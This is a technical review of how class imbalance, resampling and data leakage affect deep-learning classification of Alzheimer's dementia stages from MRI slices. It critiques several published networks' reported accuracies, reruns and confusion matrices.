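Early in training, the ratio between the lengths of the two classes' gradients roughly follows the ratio of the class sizes. When one class is 50 times larger than the other, a training step makes the network worse on the rare class if the angle between the gradients exceeds about 91 degrees, so even a slight conflict between them is enough.

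The network usually learns the rare class eventually, because that class gains influence once the network fits the common classes well and their gradients shrink. *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics* (2026) reports the same drop to 0% and the same slow recovery on most of its data sets.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, measured when a network learned to tell four handwritten digits apart, training it on 100 images each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. It could tell the common digits apart by step 40, common from rare by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other only at step 183. In their simplified mathematical model, the delay grows with the square root of the imbalance, so a 50 to 1 ratio would make the rare classes take about seven times as long to learn. Francazi and colleagues expect the time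 to grow in proportion to the ratio, which would make it 50 times as long. Under either estimate, a network that stops training too soon will have learned mainly the common stages.

### Why the most probable label favours common stages

Even a perfectly trained network would miss many cases of a rare stage, because of the rule that turns probabilities into labels. Bayes' theorem splits the probability of a stage into two factors:

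$$P(\text{stage}\mid\text{scan}) \;\propto\; P(\text{stage}) \times P(\text{scan}\mid\text{stage})$$

$P(\text{stage})$ is the prior, the stage's share of the data. $P(\text{scan}\mid\text{stage})$ is the evidence, how often people at that stage have a scan like this one. In the Kaggle set, the prior for non-demented is 50 times the prior for moderate. If a slice looks 20 times more typical of moderate dementia than of a healthy brain, non-demented is still the more probable label, by 50 to 20. Moderate becomes the more probable label only when the slice is more than 50 times more typical of it.

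This rule maximises overall accuracy. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2020) explains that the best rule for balanced accuracy ignores how common each stage is and picks the stage under which the scan is most likely. A trained network can follow that rule without further training by subtracting the logarithm of each stage's share of the training data from that stage's score, which is equivalent to dividing the stage's probability by its share. For a slice with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.07 and 0.03 from non-demented to moderate, dividing by the Kaggle shares gives 1.2, 0.86, 0.5 and 3.0, so the label changes from non-demented to moderate. The adjustment also causes more false alarms, since many slices with a 3% probability of moderate dementia come from people who don't have it. Deenadayalan and colleagues did not include this adjustment among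 their remedies.

The class prior can explain the nine missed moderate slices, but it is a poor explanation for why the network missed 131 of 135 mild ones. Non-demented slices outnumber mild ones by only 3.6 to 1, and very mild slices outnumber them by 2.5 to 1, so modest evidence from the images would overcome the prior. The mild slices do contain usable evidence, since the same design found 125 of them in another run. Most likely the run with no remedy never got far enough in training to use it.

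### What each remedy did

Researchers can change the loss or change the training data. According to *Computer-Aided Decision Support Systems of Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, a systematic review, studies of Alzheimer's disease have used class weights, synthetic images and altered copies of real ones, and some mention no remedy at all. Deenadayalan and colleagues' results for the five runs were:

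| Remedy | Recall, non-demented | Recall, very mild | Recall, mild | Recall, moderate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 63.0% | 37.9% |
| Class weights | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 57.5% | 48.1% |
| Focal loss | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 61.9% | 38.5% |
| Pixel-space SMOTE | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 70.5% | 75.2% |
| Capped oversampling | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 95.9% | 96.1% |

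The recalls for SMOTE come from the paper's table of per-class results. The paper's text repeats the no-remedy recalls by mistake. The table's figures must be right, because they correspond to 363, 227, 78 and 9 correct slices, which add up to 677 of 960, or 70.5%.

**Class weights.** This remedy multiplies each image's loss by a number that is larger for rarer stages. The obvious choice is the inverse of the class size, which would make one moderate slice count as much as 50 non-demented ones. Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*, argue that this overcorrects on real data, because images in a large class resemble one another and each new one adds less information. They replace the class size $n$ with an effective number,

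$$E_n = \frac{1-\beta^n}{1-\beta}$$

and weight each class by $1/E_n$. With $\beta = 0$ all classes have the same weight, and as $\beta$ approaches 1 the weights approach inverse class size. *Multimodal Three-Class Alzheimer's Disease Classification* (2026) uses $\beta = 0.999$. On Deenadayalan and colleagues' training set, that value would give effective numbers of about 894, 792, 466 and 44, so a moderate slice would count 20 times as much as a non-demented one, and a very mild slice 1.13 times as much.

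In Deenadayalan and colleagues' experiment, the network found none of the nine moderate slices without effective-number weights and five with them, and balanced accuracy rose by 10 points. Accuracy fell by 5.5 points, so a researcher comparing the two runs by accuracy would have rejected the one that detected moderate dementia. Strangely, recall rose from 0.70 to 0.90 for the non-demented stage, which had the lowest weight, and fell from 0.78 to 0.25 for very mild dementia. On four other medical image collections, *DAL* (2026) reports the expected pattern, in which weighted losses lower recall somewhat on the common classes. The drop in very mild recall therefore probably has little to do with the weights.

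**Focal loss.** Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, designed this loss for programs that search photographs for objects. Such a program checks up to 100,000 locations in each picture, and nearly all of them are empty background. Each one is easy and adds very little loss, but together they drown out the few locations that matter. Focal loss shrinks the loss of images that the network already handles well:

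$$\text{FL} = -(1-p_t)^{\gamma}\log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class. With $\gamma = 1$, the value that Deenadayalan and colleagues used, an image at $p_t = 0.9$ keeps a tenth of its loss and an image at $p_t = 0.5$ keeps half. The method works when the common class is easy to classify. In dementia staging, the two most common stages are the hardest to tell apart, so thousands of their slices stay near $p_t = 0.5$ and keep about half their loss. The method therefore only roughly doubles the weight of a moderate-dementia slice at $p_t = 0.01$ relative to those slices.

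That may be why focal loss barely changed the results, with the network finding 12 mild slices and no moderate ones. However, the focal-loss run also used effective-number weights, and with those weights alone the network had found five moderate slices. It is unclear why adding focal loss would undo that.

**Pixel-space SMOTE.** The name stands for synthetic minority over-sampling technique. The method makes new images for a rare class by blending two real ones. *An intelligent gradient-guided hybrid inpainting framework for brain MRI reconstruction*, which uses a variant of SMOTE on the same 6,400 images, gives the basic step as

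$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \lambda\,(x_{\text{neighbour}} - x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is a real image, $x_{\text{neighbour}}$ is one of the most similar images in its class, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Deenadayalan and colleagues applied it directly to pixel values. Their training set grew to 8,960 images, 2,240 for each stage, which means that 45 real moderate slices produced 2,195 blends.

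They object to blending the slices because nobody had aligned them with one another. If the ventricles are in slightly different places in two slices, the blend shows two faint sets of ventricles, which no real brain has. The objection is reasonable, but the blends still helped. Compared with no remedy, recall for mild dementia rose from 0.03 to 0.58, the network found all nine moderate dementia slices, and accuracy rose by 7.5 percentage points, although recall for very mild dementia fell by 11 points.

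**Capped oversampling.** Deenadayalan and colleagues' preferred remedy repeats real slices until each stage matches the largest one, but uses no slice more than ten times. That gives 2,240 slices for each of the first three stages and 450 for moderate dementia. Each time a slice comes up in training, the program flips, rotates, enlarges or shifts it slightly at random, so the copies are not identical. This partly answers Cui and colleagues' objection that a network can memorise repeated images. Mild class weights, 1.706 for moderate slices and 0.765 for the rest, make up some of the remaining gap. Together, oversampling and weighting raise the moderate stage's share of the total loss from 1% to about 13%, if all images are equally difficult.

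In principle, showing a slice ten times and multiplying its loss by ten have the same effect over a whole pass through the data. They differ in practice because the network trains on small batches, here of 64 slices. With 45 moderate slices among 4,480, about half of the batches contain none, and weighting the moderate class has no effect in those batches. With 450 among 7,170, fewer than 2% of batches contain none. Francazi and colleagues add that a gradient from one or two rare images points in a noisy direction, which scaling it up doesn't correct. In their experiments with small batches, giving the two classes gradients of equal length did not prevent the initial drop, whereas filling every batch with equal numbers from each class always prevented it.

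### A loss that gives the rare class more room

Class weights also lose much of their effect late in training. Modern networks have enough parameters to label every training image correctly. Once a network does so, the loss is close to zero for all classes, and multiplying it by a weight changes very little. Zhao and Thrampoulidis show that in their simplified model, networks trained with and without weights reach the same solution, although the weighted network learns the rare classes sooner.

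Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, proposed the vector scaling loss to get around this. It changes the scores inside the loss as well as the weight in front of it:

$$\ell = -\omega_y \log \frac{e^{\Delta_y z_y + \iota_y}}{\sum_{c} e^{\Delta_c z_c + \iota_c}}$$

Here $y$ is the true class, $\omega_y$ is an ordinary class weight, $\Delta$ multiplies each score and $\iota$ is added to it. Setting every $\Delta$ and $\omega$ to 1 and every $\iota$ to 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy. For a rare class, $\Delta$ is below 1 and $\iota$ is lower than for the common classes, which puts the class at a disadvantage during training. To fit the rare images, the network has to give their class larger raw scores. The adjustments are dropped when the network is used, so these larger scores move the decision boundary away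 from the rare class.

Kini and colleagues proved that only $\Delta$ still affects the result when simple linear classifiers are trained well past the point of zero errors. At the start of training, though, a small $\Delta$ acts like a small class weight and harms the rare class. Because $\iota$ can offset this, they argue for using both.

Tong, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Class-Balanced Deep Learning with Adaptive Vector Scaling Loss for Dementia Stage Detection*, tested the idea on Alzheimer's data. Instead of calculating $\Delta$ and $\iota$ from the class sizes, they let an automated search choose them, trying 100 combinations on the training data. They used 1,470 participants from ADNI: 365 people with normal cognition, 800 with mild cognitive impairment and 305 with Alzheimer's disease. The input was 317 measurements of brain regions for each person, such as volume and cortical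 thickness, rather than images. They trained separate classifiers for two questions and reported balanced accuracy, which is 50% for guessing:

| Method | Normal or mild cognitive impairment | Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment |
|---|---|---|
| Network, cross-entropy | 60.6% | 70.0% |
| Network, class weights | 63.3% | 70.9% |
| Network, vector scaling loss set from class sizes | 64.6% | 74.5% |
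| Network, adaptive vector scaling loss | 66.9% | 75.4% |
| Logistic regression, class weights | 65.7% | 74.2% |
| Support vector machine, class weights | 65.0% | 74.4% |

The adaptive loss gained 5 to 6 points over plain cross-entropy, several times the gain from class weights. But logistic regression with class weights, a much simpler method, came within 1.2 points of the adaptive network on both questions. The network's results also varied more than that between test folds, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points on the first question and 2.6 on the second. So these data don't show that the adaptive loss makes a deep network worth using here.

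The class imbalance in Tong and colleagues' data also runs in the opposite direction from the one in the Kaggle set. Mild cognitive impairment is the most common class, by 2.2 to 1 and 2.6 to 1, so a remedy for imbalance helps the network recognise healthy people and people with Alzheimer's disease, but may make it miss more of the early cases. Tong and colleagues don't report recall for each class, and a balanced accuracy of 66.9% is possible whether the network finds 90% of the people with mild cognitive impairment or 44%.

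### The 95.94% run and its 39 errors

Deenadayalan and colleagues present the run with capped oversampling as their main result. Its accuracy was 95.94%, and they list every error, from which the whole confusion matrix follows:

| True stage | Predicted non-demented | Predicted very mild | Predicted mild | Predicted moderate | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-demented | 476 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 480 |
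| Very mild | 23 | 311 | 2 | 0 | 336 |
| Mild | 7 | 3 | 125 | 0 | 135 |
| Moderate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Of the 39 errors, 33 are under-staging, including 23 very mild slices labelled non-demented. If the three dementia stages count as one, the network detected 450 of 480 slices with dementia, a sensitivity (or recall) of 93.8%, and cleared 476 of 480 without dementia, a specificity of 99.2%. It missed 30 slices with dementia and raised 4 false alarms. A screening test should favour false alarms over misses, because a missed patient may go without follow-up.

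Unequal class sizes cannot explain this bias towards the healthy label, because after oversampling the network was trained on as many very mild and mild slices as non-demented ones. *ADD-Net+* attributes a similar weakness to real overlap between very mild dementia and normal ageing, which resampling cannot remove.

Deenadayalan and colleagues call the pattern of errors clinically favourable. No error spans three stages, and they conclude that the network has learned the order of severity. The mild row gives some reason for doubt. A network that had learned the order should mostly mistake mild slices for the neighbouring very mild stage, but this one labelled seven of them non-demented and only three very mild.

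The network classified all nine moderate-dementia slices correctly, but with so few slices, the exact 95% interval for recall is 66% to 100%. Deenadayalan and colleagues' interval for balanced accuracy, 94.8% to 97.3%, doesn't reflect this uncertainty. They calculated it with a bootstrap, which draws new test sets at random from the existing one and scores each of them. Since the network got all nine moderate slices right, recall for that stage is 100% in every draw that includes any of them. If the true recall were 66% and recall for the other three stages stayed the same, balanced accuracy would be about 88%.

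The paper describes the accuracy as an upper bound because 91% of the test slices closely match a slice in the training set. Its reruns reveal a more basic problem.

### The same network, trained three more times

Training involves chance. A number called the seed fixes the random choices, including the network's initial parameters and the random changes to each image. Deenadayalan and colleagues trained the network again with three seeds, keeping the data split, the design and capped oversampling the same:

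| Run | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Moderate slices found | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main result, seed 42 | 95.9% | 96.1% | 9 of 9 | 0.93 |
| Rerun, seed 42 | 52.1% | 27.0% | 0 of 9 | 0.11 |
| Rerun, seed 7 | 29.0% | 39.6% | 7 of 9 | −0.01 |
| Rerun, seed 123 | 53.0% | 30.8% | 0 of 9 | 0.19 |

The reruns average 44.7% accuracy, below the 50% that comes from calling every slice non-demented. The best of them is 43 points below the main result. Deenadayalan and colleagues attribute the variation to random initialisation, but that can't fully explain it, because the main run and the first rerun used the same seed. Runs with the same seed, data and code should give nearly identical results, so something else must have differed.

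They say they could not fully reconcile the figures. Their first priority for future work is to check how the program chose the best version of the network and whether training had converged. They acknowledge that the answer affects every other result in the paper.

One possible cause is the stopping rule. The program keeps the version with the best macro F1 on the validation set and stops if that score has not improved for 30 passes through the data. Because the validation set has ten moderate slices, the score fluctuates, and in the main run it did so for the first 60 passes. An early score that was high by chance could have ended a rerun before the network had learned much. The main run went the full 100 passes.

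The reruns also show that balanced accuracy can mislead. The run with seed 7 has the highest balanced accuracy of the three but the lowest accuracy, and its Matthews correlation is slightly below zero, which means its labels were no better than chance. Seven moderate slices account for 19 of its 40 points of balanced accuracy.

The paper describes eleven training runs: the main one, four with other remedies or none, three with parts of the network removed, and the three reruns. All but the main run had accuracies between 29% and 71%. The three reduced networks, all trained with capped oversampling, scored 63%, 61% and 52%. Removing either the BiLSTM or the attention layer lowered accuracy by more than 30 points, but removing both lowered it no more than removing one. It would be odd for two layers to add nothing separately but 33 points together. It seems more likely that the main run differed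 from the other ten in some unidentified way.

Deenadayalan and colleagues support the comparison with a McNemar test, which takes the test slices that only one of two networks labelled correctly and checks whether one network got more of them right than chance would explain. The p-value for the full network against the plain convolutional one is about $10^{-76}$, which shows that one of these two trained networks was more accurate than the other on these slices. The test can't show that the design caused the difference, because it doesn't account for how much a design's accuracy varies between training runs.

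The ranking of the remedies is also doubtful, because each remedy had only one run, and changing the seed alone moved accuracy by 24 points and the number of moderate slices found from none to seven. The odd results for class weights and focal loss fall within that range. So does most of SMOTE's advantage in accuracy, although its recall of 0.58 for mild dementia is a larger improvement. The safest conclusion from the experiment is that overall accuracy can hide missed stages. The plain convolutional network with capped oversampling and the full network with no remedy both had an accuracy of 63%, but the first found all nine moderate slices and the second found none. Their balanced accuracies were 77.6% and 37.9%.

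The authors deserve credit for publishing the reruns, since the main result would have looked solid without them. The abstract gives the 95.94% but not the reruns.

### The test on OASIS scans

Deenadayalan and colleagues also tested the network on slices that they cut from OASIS scans, with no further training. Accuracy was 71.2%, balanced accuracy 69.5% and macro F1 68.7%. They attribute the 25-point drop to testing on an independent group of patients. But the Kaggle images probably come from OASIS-1, so some of the same people may be in both sets, and the drop may reflect differences in how the two sets of slices were prepared.

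Whether 71.2% is a good result depends on the class sizes, which the paper doesn't report. If the test set had the proportions of the OASIS set on Kaggle, the majority-class baseline would be 78%, which is higher than the network's accuracy. If it included only the people with a CDR score, the baseline would be about 57%. The four stages may also have been equally common, which would make the baseline 25%. The Matthews correlation of 0.62 is some evidence for this, because an accuracy of 71% gives almost exactly that value when the stages are equally common and the network uses each label equally often.

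The results also include a macro recall of 0.6948 and a "mean sensitivity" of 0.7316. Sensitivity is another word for recall, so the two numbers should match. One average may leave out a stage or weight the stages differently, but without the recall for each stage, a reader can't tell why they differ or how many of the very mild cases the network found.

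## ADD-Net and its re-test: the rarest stage found, very mild dementia missed

Deenadayalan and colleagues divided their slices into training and test sets before rebalancing the data. In *ADD-Net*, Fareed, Zikria and colleagues (2022) instead enlarged the whole Kaggle set from 6,400 images to 12,800 before dividing it. They reported 98.63% accuracy for a small convolutional network. The same network had reached 66.1% on the unbalanced images, according to *ADD-Net+*, a re-test that Timothy Adeyemi published in 2026.

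The enlargement method, SMOTE-Tomek, first adds blended images made by SMOTE to the rarer stages. It then deletes Tomek links, which are pairs of images from different stages that are each other's closest match. The enlarged set has exactly 12,800 images, 3,200 for each of the four stages, so the second step seems to have deleted nothing.

The abstract of *ADD-Net* lists a precision of 98.63%, a recall of 98.58% and an F1 of 98.61%, but no figures for single stages. Still, the accuracy of 98.63% limits how many images of any one stage the network can have misclassified. Fareed and colleagues tested on 20% of the enlarged set, or 2,560 images, about 640 per stage, so the network made 35 errors. Even if all 35 fell on one stage, recall for that stage would be about 94.5%. The network therefore did not miss a stage on this test set, but half of the test images were synthetic.

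Much the same team published stage-by-stage figures for a sister network a month later. Ahmed, Er and colleagues (2022), in *DAD-Net*, enlarged the same 6,400 images to 12,788 with ADASYN, a variant of SMOTE that makes more blends where a rare stage is hardest to learn. They too split afterwards. Accuracy rose from 90.00% to 99.22%, and the AUC for each stage changed as follows:

| Stage | AUC without balancing | AUC with balancing |
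|---|---|---|
| Non-demented | 92.01% | 99.99% |
| Very mild | 88.50% | 98.94% |
| Mild | 86.53% | 99.99% |
| Moderate | 81.25% | 99.99% |

Moderate dementia went from the lowest score to tied for the highest, and very mild dementia ended up with the lowest. The overall AUC without balancing was 98.41%, higher than the AUC for any single stage. The mean of the four stages is 87.1%, so Ahmed and colleagues probably calculated the overall AUC by pooling the decisions for all stages.

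The 81.25% AUC may also indicate the network's recall for moderate dementia. If the team drew the curves from the final labels instead of the probabilities, each AUC is the mean of recall and specificity. A network that found five of eight moderate slices and raised no false alarms would then score exactly 81.25%. Its recall would be 63%, even though its accuracy was 90%.

### How resampling first contaminates the test set

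The moderate stage has 64 real slices, so SMOTE has to make 3,136 blends to reach 3,200. Every blend uses two real slices, which means that each real slice goes into about 98 blends. The program then shuffles all 3,200 images and sends 60% to training, 20% to validation and 20% to testing. The expected result for all four stages is:

| Stage | Real slices | Blends added | Real slices in the test set | Blends in the test set |
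|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-demented | 3,200 | 0 | 640 | 0 |
| Very mild | 2,240 | 960 | 448 | 192 |
| Mild | 896 | 2,304 | 179 | 461 |
| Moderate | 64 | 3,136 | 13 | 627 |
| Total | 6,400 | 6,400 | 1,280 | 1,280 |

For each of the 627 moderate blends in the test set, there is an 84% chance that at least one of its two parent slices is in the training set. The training set also contains other blends of the same parents. If SMOTE picks each partner from a slice's five nearest neighbours, it makes about ten blends of each slice with each neighbour, which differ only in their mixing proportions. Around six of those ten go to training, so the network has already trained on blends with proportions on either side of those in the image it has to label.

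The real test slices also leaked into training, since each of the 13 real moderate-dementia slices in the test set was used to make about 59 training images.

Whether an image is a blend is also a clue to its stage. Of the 6,400 blends, 49% are moderate, 36% mild, 15% very mild and none non-demented. A network that learned only to detect blending, for example from the faint double outlines that Deenadayalan and colleagues describe, could rule out the non-demented label without learning anything about dementia. Boudegzdame, Sedki and colleagues found in *SMOTE* that models do learn to detect the noise that oversampling adds. Detecting blends helps only on a test set that also contains them.

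The new class mix also changes what accuracy measures. Moderate dementia makes up 1% of the real images but 25% of the enlarged set. The majority-class baseline drops from 50% to 25%, and accuracy becomes nearly the same as balanced accuracy.

Demircioğlu (2024), in *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics*, measured how much resampling before splitting the data can inflate a score. Radiomics turns scans into tables of measurements, often thousands per patient. Demircioğlu took 15 such tables, mostly from cancer patients, and trained models on each one twice, once with resampling before the split and once with resampling only inside the training data. Resampling before the split raised the AUC by up to 0.34. On random data, where the AUC should be 0.5, it produced values as high as 0.90. Methods that only discard images from the larger class raised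 the AUC by at most 0.042.

The inflation grew by about 0.10 for each step up in the ratio between the classes, and the most unbalanced table had a ratio of only 4 to 1, compared with 50 to 1 in the Kaggle set. Demircioğlu studied two-class problems with simpler models, so the figures don't transfer directly, but they make the 99.99% for moderate dementia look much less impressive.

But blends can't account for all of ADD-Net's 98.63% accuracy. About 640 test images were real non-demented slices, and SMOTE made no blends from that class. Most of the 448 real very mild slices probably had no blend in the training set either, since SMOTE made only 960 blends from 2,240 slices. Even if all 35 of the network's errors were on real test slices, it labelled at least 97% of those slices correctly.

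Other teams have done the same. Azam, Ashraf and colleagues (2026) complain in *EigenGradCAM with AugSmooth* that almost every paper on four-stage classification reuses some version of the Kaggle set. Researchers can now repeat the mistake without resampling anything themselves, because Li's collection contains 12,800 images that are already augmented and balanced. Anyone who splits it at random risks putting versions of the same slice in both the training and test sets.

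### An attempt to measure the leakage

Adeyemi kept ADD-Net's compact design but split the data before resampling it, reversing ADD-Net's order. The real images were divided into 4,480 for training, 960 for validation and 960 for testing, and SMOTE-Tomek was then applied only to the training images. Class weights had failed in early trials, with F1 close to zero for the rare stages, so Adeyemi used them only to correct the slight imbalance left after resampling.

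The new version, ADD-Net+, also has squeeze-and-excitation attention, a small module that learns which of a layer's filters to strengthen. For training, the original used stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size. ADD-Net+ uses Adam, which adapts the step for each parameter, and an overall step size that shrinks and periodically resets. It also uses label smoothing, which lowers the target probability for the true stage from 1 to 0.94.

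ADD-Net+ had an accuracy of 89.69%, nine points below the original. To find out where the difference came from, Adeyemi trained four versions:

| Version | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling first, plain network, gradient descent | Enlarged set | 64.01% |
| Split first, plain network, gradient descent | 960 real slices | 55.73% |
| The same with attention | 960 real slices | 55.62% |
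| The same with attention and the new training method (ADD-Net+) | 960 real slices | 89.69% |

The first two rows come from different test sets, so the gap of about 8 points between them is not a clean estimate of the effect of leakage, as Adeyemi also warns. Labelling every image non-demented would score 25% on the first set and 50% on the second, so the first network is 39 points above its baseline and the second only 6. The true effect of leakage could be larger or smaller than 8 points.

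A bigger problem is that the first row, which is supposed to repeat the protocol that gave Fareed and colleagues 98.63%, reached 64.01%. Adeyemi blames training settings that the original paper doesn't fully specify. The original ran for 40 passes through the data in batches of 8 images, and the re-test ran for 80 passes in batches of 32, so the re-test made about half as many updates. Since the re-test did not reproduce the old result, it can't show how much of that result came from leakage. Elsewhere, Adeyemi attributes the nine-point gap to the protocol, but the four runs don't support that.

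Attention made almost no difference, since the scores of 55.73% and 55.62% are 535 and 534 correct slices out of 960. The new training method added 327 correct slices (34 points), which is nearly all of the improvement. Adeyemi says so too, but the method changed several things at once and each version was run only once. Deenadayalan and colleagues' reruns had a spread of 24 points, so single runs are weak evidence for small differences, though a 34-point gain is probably too large to be chance.

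DAD-Net's result also suggests that how well a network trains matters more here than class balancing. DAD-Net reached 90.00% without balancing, while ADD-Net, from much the same team and on the same images, reached 66.1%.

A cleaner experiment would set some real slices aside first, then resample the rest before splitting it, as in the original order. Scoring the trained network stage by stage on both the real slices and the resampled test set would separate the effect of leakage from that of the change in class mix.

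### Where the 99 errors fell

Adeyemi reports recall and precision for each stage, along with the main error rates. Together they determine the whole confusion matrix:

| True stage | Predicted non-demented | Predicted very mild | Predicted mild | Predicted moderate | Support | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-demented | 453 | 23 | 4 | 0 | 480 | 0.944 | 0.880 |
| Very mild | 60 | 270 | 6 | 0 | 336 | 0.804 | 0.909 |
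| Mild | 2 | 4 | 128 | 0 | 134 | 0.955 | 0.928 |
| Moderate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The network labelled 60 of the 336 very mild slices non-demented, and these made up most of its 99 errors. It also labelled two mild slices non-demented, so it missed 62 of the 480 slices from people with dementia, or 13%.

The network detected very mild dementia worst, although it is the second most common stage in the Kaggle set. Recall was 15 points higher for mild dementia, which has fewer than half as many slices. The rarest stage had a perfect score, so a reader who checked only that stage, expecting class imbalance to cause missed cases, would not notice how poorly the network detected very mild dementia.

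Balanced accuracy doesn't reveal the weak stage here. It is 92.6%, higher than the accuracy of 89.69%, because recall on ten moderate slices counts for a quarter of it. The mean recall of the other three stages is 90.1%. When the weak stage is a common one, an average that weights every stage equally can overstate the network's performance.

The perfect recall for moderate dementia is weak evidence because it rests on only ten slices. Its exact 95% interval runs from 69% to 100%. If the true recall were about 80%, as it is for very mild dementia, the network would still get all ten right roughly one time in nine. The difference between mild and very mild dementia is much more certain, with intervals of about 90% to 98% for mild and 76% to 84% for very mild. All these intervals assume that the slices are independent, which is almost certainly false.

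### Normal ageing or familiar brains

Some evidence supports Adeyemi's view that the network misses very mild cases because they overlap with normal ageing. In 83 of the 99 errors, the network confused the non-demented and very mild stages, and it was least confident about the very mild stage. When Adeyemi compressed the network's internal features into a two-dimensional map, the non-demented and very mild slices overlapped while the other stages formed separate clusters.

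However, the same network ranks the two groups very well. Its AUC for very mild dementia against everything else is 0.974. Mild and moderate slices are easy to tell apart from very mild ones and may inflate that figure, but even if every one of those comparisons were perfect, the AUC against non-demented slices alone would be at least 0.967. Li, Ung and Correia's best AUC for the same two groups, on people new to the network, was 0.60. Their networks were simpler, but the gap is very large, and if the brains overlapped as much as Adeyemi suggests, they should not be so easy to rank.

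Another possible explanation is that the network had already seen most of the test brains during training. Adeyemi's split keeps synthetic images related to the test images out of the training set, but the Kaggle files carry no patient identifiers, so slices from one person can still appear in both sets. Adeyemi lists this as a limitation. *PCA-Enhanced Deep Features for Alzheimer’s Disease Stage Classification with EFMM* uses the same images and, for the same reason, claims only image-level accuracy.

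For the moderate stage, the overlap is almost certain. *XDementNET* reports that the set includes two people with moderate dementia, with 32 slices each. Validation and testing together took about 20 of these 64 slices, so each person must have had at least 12 or so in training. The network could therefore have found all ten moderate test slices just by recognising these two people.

Balancing makes this easier. The training set had about 2,240 images per stage after SMOTE-Tomek, and the rarer the stage, the fewer people those images came from:

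| Stage | People in the set | Training images per person after balancing | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-demented | 100 | 22 | 0.944 |
| Very mild | 70 | 32 | 0.804 |
| Mild | 28 | 80 | 0.955 |
| Moderate | 2 | 1,120 | 1.000 |

Among the three dementia stages, recall is lower for stages with more people. The model memorizing individual brains would produce this pattern, but so would disease severity, because the brain shrinks more as dementia advances. We therefore can't tell from this pattern which is responsible. Memorization doesn't explain the high recall for the non-demented stage, though, since that stage has the most people.

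Both explanations are probably partly right. Very mild dementia is hard to see on a scan, and the network probably made up for much of that difficulty by recognizing brains it had seen in training. *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* reports that networks scored about 96% on OASIS slices with random labels, so they can use familiarity in this way. If familiarity helped here, the recall of 0.804 is too high for new patients, and the perfect score for moderate dementia is almost no evidence of how well the network would detect it in them.

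### What a lower threshold could recover

For some of the 60 missed slices, the model may have scored very mild dementia only slightly below non-demented. A different rule for choosing the label would recover those slices.

Average precision measures ranking separately from the rule. It sorts all 960 slices by their probability of very mild dementia and moves a cut-off down the list. At each step $n$ it records the precision $P_n$ and the recall $R_n$ of calling everything above the cut-off very mild, and adds up the precisions, weighted by the gain in recall:

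$$\text{AP} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

A perfect ranking gives an average precision of 1, and a random one gives roughly the stage's share of the test set, here 0.35. Adeyemi reports 0.976 for very mild dementia and 0.955 for non-demented, and concludes that the low recall is mainly due to where the threshold is set. The two values look swapped, because the stages have almost identical AUCs, and at equal AUC the more common stage, here non-demented, normally has the higher average precision. Even if the value for very mild dementia is 0.955, it is still far above 0.35 and supports the same conclusion.

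Adeyemi gives no recall at any other threshold, but the AUC allows a rough estimate of how many more very mild slices a lower threshold could find. If the scores of very mild slices and of all other slices follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUC of 0.974, a threshold that caught 90% of the very mild slices would wrongly flag about 44 of the other 624. The network now finds 270 very mild slices with 27 false alarms, so the lower threshold would find about 32 more and add about 17 false alarms. That could well be worthwhile in a memory clinic, depending on how much harm each kind of error does.

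The researcher would have to choose the threshold on the validation slices, because choosing it on the test slices would inflate the result. A threshold taken from another network wouldn't be suitable either, because ADD-Net+'s confidence differs from its actual accuracy by 8.4 percentage points on average. This confidence is slightly too high on the least certain slices and too low on slices with confidence around 0.6 to 0.7.

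This also conflicts with Adeyemi's other explanation, that very mild dementia overlaps with normal ageing. If the network ranks very mild slices this well, overlap can't be the main reason it misses them. If the overlap is severe, the good ranking must come from something else, such as the network having already seen the same brains, and it will not hold up on new people. Changing the threshold only trades missed cases against false alarms and can't improve the ranking. With Li, Ung and Correia's AUC of 0.60, the same bell-curve estimate implies that catching 90% of people with very mild dementia would mean wrongly flagging about 82% of healthy people.

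## Splitting scans by image or by patient

A network can label a test slice from memory only if it was trained on other slices of the same brain, which depends on how the researcher divided the data. In a slice-level split, the researcher divides all the slices at random, so nearly everyone has slices in both the training set and the test set. In a subject-level split, the researcher divides the people, so each person's slices all go into the same set. Clinics need to know how a network performs on new patients, and only a subject-level split measures that. The two common image collections have too few people at the rarest stage for a subject-level split to be useful for that stage.

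### Two people behind the moderate class

Sifat and colleagues counted the people in the OASIS set by tracing the slice captions back to participants. The counts for the Kaggle set come from *XDementNET*.

| Stage | People in OASIS-1 | People in Kaggle set | People in OASIS set | Slices in OASIS set | Slices divided by 61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-demented | 316 | 100 | 285 | 67,222 | 1,102 |
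| Very mild | 70 | 70 | 58 | 13,725 | 225 |
| Mild | 28 | 28 | 21 | 5,002 | 82 |
| Moderate | 2 | 2 | 2 | 488 | 8 |

The last column is inferred from the OASIS slice counts. All four counts divide exactly by 61, which suggests that each scan supplied 61 slices. That gives four scans per person for moderate dementia and an average of 3.9 for the other stages, which fits the description by Marcus and colleagues, who scanned each person three or four times in one session. Deenadayalan and colleagues also took 61 slices from each scan, at positions 100 to 160, when they made their own OASIS test images. The 488 moderate slices therefore almost certainly come from two people, with four scans each and 61 slices per scan.

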